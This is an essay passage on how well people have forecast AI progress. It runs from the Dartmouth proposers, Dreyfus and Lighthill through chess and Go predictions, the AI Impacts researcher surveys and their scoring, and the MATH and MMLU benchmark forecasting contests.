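The Dartmouth proposers seem to have assumed that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so there was little reason to expect trouble with parsing an English sentence, which any child can do. The assumption was wrong, but nobody had yet collected the evidence against it. One warning sign was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which one of the proposers had designed, had 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected such a machine to think also had to believe that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thinking.

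Early progress in machine translation misled researchers in the same way. Dreyfus quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, as saying that researchers quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was close. Those problems were the simplest ones. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the researchers got plenty of fast feedback, but on a different task from the one they were forecasting.

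### The insiders nobody quotes

Some of the founders' colleagues disagreed with them. In 1963 Shannon expected that the next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb programming but nothing spectacular from neural networks. He thought the question of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Neural networks did not produce spectacular results until about 2012, so Shannon was roughly right about their pace.

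John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, was also unconvinced. At a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He gave no date, so the prediction could not be proved wrong. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

The earliest survey of the field that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992, but nearly three quarters of the respondents had given longer estimates. They were more cautious than the field's reputation for promising thinking machines by 1980 would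 suggest. However, the survey followed several years of disappointment, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell how typical Simon and Minsky were when they made their predictions.

### Dreyfus: right about the pace, wrong about the limits

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Brey (2001) writes that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, hired him to assess Newell and Simon's program and published his report over their objections.

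Dreyfus argued that people can do three things that a digital computer cannot. They keep a mass of possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness, separate the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and leave an ambiguity open until they need to settle it. In his example, a person betting on a horse can take account of the news that it is allergic to goldenrod without first running through every other possible allergy, quarrel or accident. A computer would have to check an endless list of such possibilities or leave some out.

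He used this to predict that computers would do well at rote tasks and at simple formal ones such as logic and checkers, but would make only slight progress on chess, Go and difficult proofs. He thought that translation, riddles and recognizing varied or distorted patterns were beyond any digital computer, and that the boundary was "near".

Dreyfus was right about the pace of progress when most of the prominent people in the field were wrong. He said in 1965 that the 1957 predictions were nowhere near coming true, and by 1967 they still hadn't. He also described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty, which soon fitted machine translation very well. After US agencies had spent about $16 million on it, an official committee reported in 1966 that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled the funding.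 People tend to forget Dreyfus's correct prediction that a chess player who could ask a machine to count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent. From the late 1990s, players held tournaments that allowed this kind of computer help.

Digital computers have since passed all of his limits. They beat the world's best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and by 2016 they could also translate ordinary text usefully and recognise objects in photographs taken from almost any angle.

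Dreyfus's first embarrassment came much sooner, over his claim that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious reply, the MIT AI researcher Papert (1968) describes setting up a game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. That was true, but he had used the fact as evidence for a limit on AI, which was a prediction.

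How harshly we should judge Dreyfus depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser reads him as meaning computers programmed with 1960s methods, and finds his critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. This reading has some support, because Dreyfus quoted Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single component has a simple job, which is a fair description of a neural network. Armstrong and colleagues also admire the report, but they think it plainly implies a limit on what digital machines can do. The text supports them, since Dreyfus wrote that machines able to do such tasks "could not be digital computers". Modern neural networks run on digital computers.

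Papert pointed out at the time that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible computers from the failures of very small ones, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. By 2015, a Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. Dreyfus also tended to treat the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Practitioners were better placed to spot both errors because they were errors about computing, but people didn't need to understand computing to notice that the promised results weren't arriving.

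### Lighthill's 25-year forecast

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published the *Lighthill Report*, which contained a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill and replies from Sutherland and other scientists. Lighthill, who was famous for his work on fluid flow, described his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

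Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 options at each step must check 900 sequences to look two steps ahead and 729 million to look six steps ahead. General-purpose methods that worked on toy problems were therefore too slow to be practical on real ones unless the programmer added detailed knowledge of the problem. Lighthill was right about this for the programs of 1973, and he was also right that chess programs then played no better than human amateurs.

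Lighthill also made a dated forecast, which the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki summarises. He divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the work on robots and general problem solving that was meant to connect them. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the brain research would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the connecting work.

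James Lighthill's 1973 forecast of AI's next 25 years was fairly accurate on automation and brain research. By 1998, engineers were using techniques from AI without calling them that, and computer models of the brain had become a normal part of neuroscience. He was wrong to expect robotics research to decline. In 1997 a small NASA rover was finding its own way around rocks on Mars, and robotics laboratories were growing.

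Lighthill's forecast was partly self-fulfilling for a while. The British government used his report as grounds for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. It restored funding in the 1980s, after Japan announced a large AI programme. Someone checking in 1980 whether British researchers had given up on robots would therefore have given his forecast too much credit.

### Chess: a bet and a straight line

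Simon's chess prediction rested on a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw were still writing. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the program in 35 moves. Some people doubted the prediction from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a man who recalls that he had read about the program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He misremembers the year of the talk, so he may have other details wrong too.

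At a gathering of AI researchers in Edinburgh in August 1968, McCarthy lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, each bet Levy £250 that this would happen, and Papert later joined them. In 1978 Levy won a match against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ to 1½.

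Levy, a chess player, had beaten some of the best-informed AI researchers at predicting their own field. But two years earlier he had also written that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, that he doubted a program would become an International Master (the rank below grandmaster) before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

Levy was right about the extra ten years, though only just. By 1988 Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1989 it beat Levy four games to none. McCarthy's forecast had been 11 years too early, and Levy's had become much too late. Levy attributed his doubts to the lack of new ideas in computer chess over two decades. He was right about that lack, but new ideas turned out not to be necessary for computers to play better chess.

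Chess programs play better when they look further ahead, which takes more calculation, so steady growth in computing power produced steady growth in their ratings. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated this trend in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He noted that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players stayed at around 2,800, and projected that the programs would overtake them in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Kurzweil's date was about a year late, and a similar projection by Russell and Norvig was slightly closer.

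Kurzweil had built systems that read text and recognised speech, but he didn't write chess programs, and an outsider could have looked up everything the extrapolation needed. He was less accurate when he had no trend to extrapolate. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge 172 statements he made in 1999 about the world of 2009, many of them about how people would use computers. In 42% of their assessments, the volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true. In 46% they rated it false or weakly false, and in the rest they couldn't classify it. That is a respectable score for specific claims about ten years ahead. Kurzweil himself counted 127 out of 147 as right.

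Trend lines became useful for forecasting computer chess once there was a long enough record of results. In 1957 there was hardly any rating history to extend, and Simon based his forecast on a handful of programs and a theory of how people think. By the late 1980s, forecasters had two decades of tournament results to extend.

### Go: the trend that broke

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Counting pieces is a quick way to judge who is ahead in chess, but Go has no quick way to do this. The method that had beaten Kasparov at chess was therefore of little use in Go.

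In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. Hut was a keen player but an outsider to AI. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of the programs, and it probably explains his forecast. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, about 81 years earlier than Hut's hundred-year estimate.

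Go programs began to improve quickly in 2006, when the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it judges a move by playing out many games from that point, largely at random, and counting how often it wins, so it no longer needs a rule for working out who is ahead. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing well.

Go handicaps, the extra stones a weaker player starts with, give a rough measure of the progress that followed. In August 2008 a program called MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 a program called Zen did it with four. A straight line through those two games predicts an even game with a professional in early 2015. But in March 2014 Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, still needed four stones to beat a professional, and a line from the 2008 game to that one predicts an even game in late 2018.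 These are single games against different opponents, so neither date is very reliable, and an even game with a professional is still some way short of beating the best player in the world.

Forecasters in 2014 gave later dates. That spring, *Wired* asked Coulom, a leading builder of Go programs, when a program would win without a handicap. He said "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an outsider, noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate. Bostrom's estimate from the trend was therefore the same as Coulom's.

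In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts were both about eight years too late.

AlphaGo broke the trend because it added neural networks that the earlier programs lacked. Its developers trained one network on 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. They improved it by having it play against itself, and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. These networks let the search consider only promising moves and judge a position without playing every game to the end. On the scale DeepMind used, AlphaGo running on a single machine was rated about 2,890, compared with about 1,930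 for Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had far more computing power and staff than the hobbyists and small academic teams who had produced the earlier trend.

In December 2014, about seven months after Coulom's interview, two research groups published neural networks that predicted expert Go moves well. Before that, the best evidence was inside DeepMind, where some of the researchers worked. Coulom knew more about Go programs than almost anyone, but he needed to know that a well-funded company was trying a different method and that it was working. In this case, expertise in the subject helped very little with forecasting, while working on the leading system would have helped a great deal.

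Expertise in Go did not help either. Lee had seen the October games, thought AlphaGo was clearly weaker than he was, and expected to win five games to none or four to one. He was probably right about the October version, but he had in effect used the no-change baseline, and AlphaGo had kept improving for five months.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Instead of relying on famous forecasts, one can collect every dated prediction available. Two researchers did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in 2012, with the spreadsheet error that Grace later found.

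Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where someone gave a range. The years were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but one cluster fell 16 to 25 years after the predictions were made. It included 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that the paper counted as expert and 13 of the 33 (39%) that it counted as non-expert. Because of the error, the comparison between those two groups means little. But the cluster also appeared in Armstrong's later recount by group, except among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

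A cynical explanation for predicting AI in twenty years is that the date is near enough to make the work sound important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala tested another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and the data did not support it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

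AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't really about human-level AI. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions that remained. People writing before 2000 expected about as long a wait for AI as people writing after 2000. If forecasters had been closing in on a fixed date, the later ones should have expected a shorter wait. This is only weak evidence that they weren't closing in on one, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

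AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The groups were tiny, with 13, 16, 6 and 6 people respectively. In predictions made before 2000, the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. The AI researchers' predictions were clearly too early, but several of the researchers were writing in the field's first years, when nearly everyone who gave a date was too early.

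These differences could mean that AGI researchers knew something others didn't, or they could come from selection, since people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Consistent with this, dates in surveys tended to be roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on 1990s mailing lists, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012.

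Even a perfect collection of predictions could not have shown by 2012 who forecast well, because human-level AI did not yet exist. Only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. The other 80 could still turn out to be too early, right or too late.

Many of the statements weren't proper forecasts either. If an interviewer asks whether AI will exist by 2060 and a researcher says yes, the collection records 2060, although the researcher may expect it by 2030. Most of the forecasters gave no probability with their date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. To test AI researchers' forecasting without waiting for human-level AI, someone has to ask a defined group of them for probabilities on nearer and narrower milestones, as Grace and colleagues did in their 2016 survey.

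## Surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish machine learning papers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents are practitioners, most of them at universities. In 2016 the organisers asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, as well as when it would reach human level. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to check the answers.

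### The respondents and the questions

In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 22% replied. They surveyed the same two conferences again in the summer of 2022, when 738 people (17% of those contacted) took part. In October 2023 they added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026.

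Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI's dangers. Respondents could earn $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire. In 2023 each got four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, which the organisers call the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half, given the fixed-years framing, usually estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

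### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 tasks about six and a half years after the 2016 survey. The tasks included folding laundry, winning at the video game Angry Birds and writing a high-school history essay. Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers because none of the fixed years had arrived. A lab may need up to a year to carry out a feasible task, so Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and allowed one more year for the work and the announcement.

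By Levermore's estimate, the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21.

For each task, Levermore rounded down to the last of the three stated probabilities whose date had passed. The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so the forecast counted as 10%. AI could write such programs by 2023, so the error was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Levermore worried that rounding down was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points instead gives an overall score of about 0.22.

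Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Lengthening every forecast timeline by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and shortening every timeline by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse. On average, the researchers had judged the pace of progress about right.

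They were much worse at judging which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible but had no idea which, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore judged the researchers more favorably because randomly reassigning their forecasts to other tasks gave a worse score, 0.31. But that baseline is easier to beat than giving every task the same chance, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

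The researchers got the total right because their mistakes cancelled out. Six tasks became feasible after getting only about a 10% to 25% chance:

- generating video from a photograph
- transcribing speech
- writing Python
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining the system's own moves in a game

Respondents gave three video game tasks and folding laundry at least an even chance of becoming feasible, but none of the four did. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol only months before the survey, which may have led respondents to expect AI to master other games next. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017.

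### How much depends on the rulings

Levermore first published a score of 0.19. According to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, another copy of the same analysis, the score rose to 0.21 after Levermore changed two rulings, one on the game StarCraft and one on explaining moves in a game.

DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft players in December 2018, but it read the positions of units from the game's software, and the survey asked for a program that plays from video of the screen. The ruling on StarCraft can't have changed the average error, because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task counts as done. The whole change came from the other task, which had a forecast of 10%. Counting it as done raised its error from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 tasks.

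Levermore ruled that AI had not managed the history essay, because no public case existed of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks. One reader then asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and gave it to a history teacher, who marked it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would probably qualify. Counting the essay as done would also push the score to about 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time.

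Levermore acknowledged this uncertainty, giving a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved. Labs may also have achieved some tasks without announcing it. The result suggests that the researchers weren't wildly wrong about the overall pace over six years, but it is too uncertain for the second decimal place to be meaningful.

### The same tasks in 2026

Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years, so researchers thought each was as likely as not to be feasible by mid-2026. Levermore had already counted six of them as done by February 2023. For the forecasts to be well calibrated, only one or two more had to become feasible in the following three years. AI has probably managed at least two, reading text aloud like a voice actor and imitating a pop star's new song, though both judgments depend on the listener. The forecasts for these tasks look about right or slightly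 too late. The essay task had a median of seven years, and AI met that forecast almost exactly on time if GPT-4 counts.

They did far worse on mathematics. The median researcher expected AI to take 35 years, until 2051, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. The forecast was about 26 years too late. Among researchers surveyed in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, found by its AI agents.

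The 2023 respondents may also have overrated how hard their own line of work is to automate. Those who forecast the automation of every job had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers, 91, compared with 77 for science and 56 for health care. Respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have influenced their answers. Still, Levermore had already found that AI was improving at coding faster than the 2016 respondents expected. People know the difficult parts of their own jobs in detail, which could make other jobs look simpler.

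Some of the 2023 forecasts were for much nearer dates. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. Coding agents could do this by the end of 2025, only about two years earlier.

### The thirteen-year shift

Nobody can score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence yet, but it's possible to check whether they were stable. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people:

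| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which machines could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The larger sample in 2023 does not explain the jump, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

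OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, so respondents had good reason to revise their forecasts. But if 2047 was a sensible date in 2023, the 2022 group's forecast was thirteen years too late, even though GPT-3, which had shown the potential of this approach, had been public for two years. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the month the 2022 survey closed, so OpenAI's staff had evidence that most conference authors would not see until March 2023. Rémi Coulom similarly forecast the future of Go programs in 2014 without knowing what DeepMind was building.

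Other survey results suggest that respondents never held these dates very firmly. The date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2016 and 2023 dates for 18 of the specific tasks and found that 15 had moved later. Some of that is to be expected, since some of the early dates people once considered possible had passed without the tasks being done. But high-level machine intelligence includes all of those tasks, and its date moved 14 years earlier over the same period.

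These comparisons are between surveys of mostly different people. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their full sample gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, in line with the surveys before and after it. Among the people who answered twice, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so it may be noise. If so, a practitioner's answer can shift by more than a decade in three years for no particular reason.

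The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That will be the first part of their forecast we can check, but we can learn very little about their judgment from one event forecast at 10%.

### Different wording, different dates

The organisers assign the two framings at random, so both groups should hold the same beliefs on average, but their forecasts differ. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a date gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. For a song good enough for the top forty, the first group gave a 50% chance within ten years and the second gave 27.5% for the same period.

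The two groups still differed in 2023, with one forecasting about 2040 (17 years away) and the other about 2057 (34 years away). Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the headline date of 2047.

Levermore looked at ten of the 2016 tasks and found that the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for only five, the same for three and earlier for two. Even so, the score of 0.21 covers only the half of the sample given the framing that tends to produce earlier dates.

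Levermore also quotes the organisers as saying they saw the same effect when they asked the questions of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Knowing how to build machine learning systems evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years in 2023, although machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't explain the difference, but they point out that the questions differed slightly. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Those earlier questions seem the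 most likely cause, since it is easier to name a distant date after imagining a machine doing a surgeon's job.

The organisers also estimated the date indirectly, by asking how much of the distance to human-level performance each respondent's area of AI had covered since the respondent joined it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the remaining three quarters would take another 15 years at the same rate. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far below the 93 they gave for every occupation. The projection assumes steady progress, but most respondents said progress had sped up.

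*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers by combining the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the same survey, practitioners' answers about tasks alone give a 50% chance by 2047.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that respondents hardly think about their answers. They complete the questionnaire in about fifteen minutes, and only 7.6% of the 2023 sample said they had previously thought a great deal about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues accept that individual answers are unreliable, but reply that the average of many can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other settings.

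Averaging many guesses helps when the errors are independent, because some guesses are too high and others too low, but not when everyone leans the same way. If the wording of a question pushes most people toward a later date, asking 2,778 people instead of 738 only measures the distorted opinion more precisely.

Another worry is that people with unusual views were more likely to take part, since about 85% of those contacted in 2023 did not. AI Impacts replies that low response rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. By one estimate, about 10% of people respond when a survey is sent to more than 20,000, and a similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a 4% response rate. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

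AI Impacts' most direct check for bias concerned the risk of human extinction, which critics feared would attract worried researchers to the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce that figure, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are unbiased.

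One known source of bias in the dates is uneven participation. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the rest. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. This effect is small compared with the 17-year gap between the two framings, so participation bias is probably not the surveys' biggest problem.

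The most important objection for comparing practitioners with outsiders is that the organisers chose people for their publications, not their forecasting skill. AI Impacts doesn't dispute this. Grace argues that governments have to act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, and that guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to ask machine learning researchers, but not to prefer their answers to those of a superforecaster or an economist who has studied the same evidence. Levermore had no forecasts from other groups to compare with the researchers' answers about the 32 tasks, and suggested asking technical experts, political pundits and professional forecasters the same questions.

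## The MATH and MMLU forecasting contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. Unlike the researcher surveys, this contest collected forecasts from outsiders, with deadlines only a year apart. Steinhardt, a practitioner who had helped build two of the benchmarks, also wrote down his opinion of the forecasts before the results came in.

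### What the benchmarks test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One medical question describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which of four blood vessels the surgeon must have damaged. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 43.9%, and a smaller model called UnifiedQA scored 48.9%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

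*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The problems are not multiple choice. In one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the system must work out how many different pairs he could pick (seven). The best model scored 6.9%. University students who tried 20 problems in an hour, without calculators, scored between 40% and 90%.

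The people who built the two tests made forecasts in their papers. The MMLU paper calls its benchmark "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". The MATH researchers extrapolated from how scores rose with model size and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that larger models of the same kind would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future" and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

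### The first round

Steinhardt's group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, with money from Open Philanthropy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each gave a probability distribution over the possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both their central guess and how likely they had considered the actual result. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark.

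| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) reports that they had thought any MATH score over 20% extremely unlikely. Their MATH forecast was off by 37.6 points, only slightly better than the 43.4-point error from assuming no change. Their large errors were on these two language-model benchmarks, and they did much better on the two image and video benchmarks, though they overestimated progress on one of them.

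Steinhardt had expected even less progress. The forecasters predicted that the MATH score would reach 52% by June 2025, which surprised him. He wrote in 2021 that even the top of his own range might not have included 50%. The score passed 50% three years before that date. He gave no number for 2022, so nobody can calculate his error, but he was clearly further off than the forecasters.

He also suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than he did. He based this on his impression of his colleagues and on at least one person who had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Cotra and Piper looked for other advance predictions by machine learning researchers and found none. The first round therefore shows that one practitioner was more pessimistic than the outsiders, but not how the rest of the field would have forecast.

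### Excuses for the forecasters

Steinhardt calculated that the average participant stood to win only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per deadline. But better pay evidently didn't stop forecasters from underestimating progress. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety had given a roughly 75% chance that the 2026 score would be no higher than the one already reached in 2022.

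Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which would have made some of them look more confident than they were. Samotsvety used a tool without this limit. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought afterwards that there was a 40% chance the limit explained his miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

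A better excuse for the forecasters is that a single model produced the whole jump on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Minerva on June 29, 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%. If Google had waited two more days, the forecast would have been about six points too high.

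That defence fails for MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021 and its Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022, both beating the forecast of 57.1% months before its target date. The defence is only partly convincing for MATH, because the Google team also tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public. That model scored 19.1%, so the published results had understated what existing models could do.

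Google reached Minerva's score in fairly simple steps. It started with PaLM, a general language model that scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. This works because wrong answers usually vary more than right ones.

PaLM had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored 8.8%, which fits the MATH researchers' view that size alone would achieve little. They may have been wrong to treat the new methods as a distant prospect, since those methods arrived in about sixteen months. Their own experiments may have misled them, because scores fell when Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out their working before answering. Minerva, a larger model with far more mathematical training, wrote out its working on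 every problem.

People may also have overestimated how hard the test was. In a comment on Cotra and Piper's essay, Matthew Barnett wrote that he had looked through the dataset and that many of the problems, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. He suggested that the students had scored badly because they were short of time. If so, forecasters who judged MATH by the students' scores repeated the Dartmouth proposers' mistake of assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines.

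### Steinhardt's own forecasts

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine learning researchers to register forecasts for the following year, and on July 17, 2022 he registered his own. His *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) explains how he made them in a one-hour meeting with his research group.

For MATH, the group first looked at the past trend, in which the best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month. At that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%. They then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as choosing among its answers more cleverly or training it on more mathematics, and guessed that these would add 21 points if a large organisation tried, which also gave 71%.

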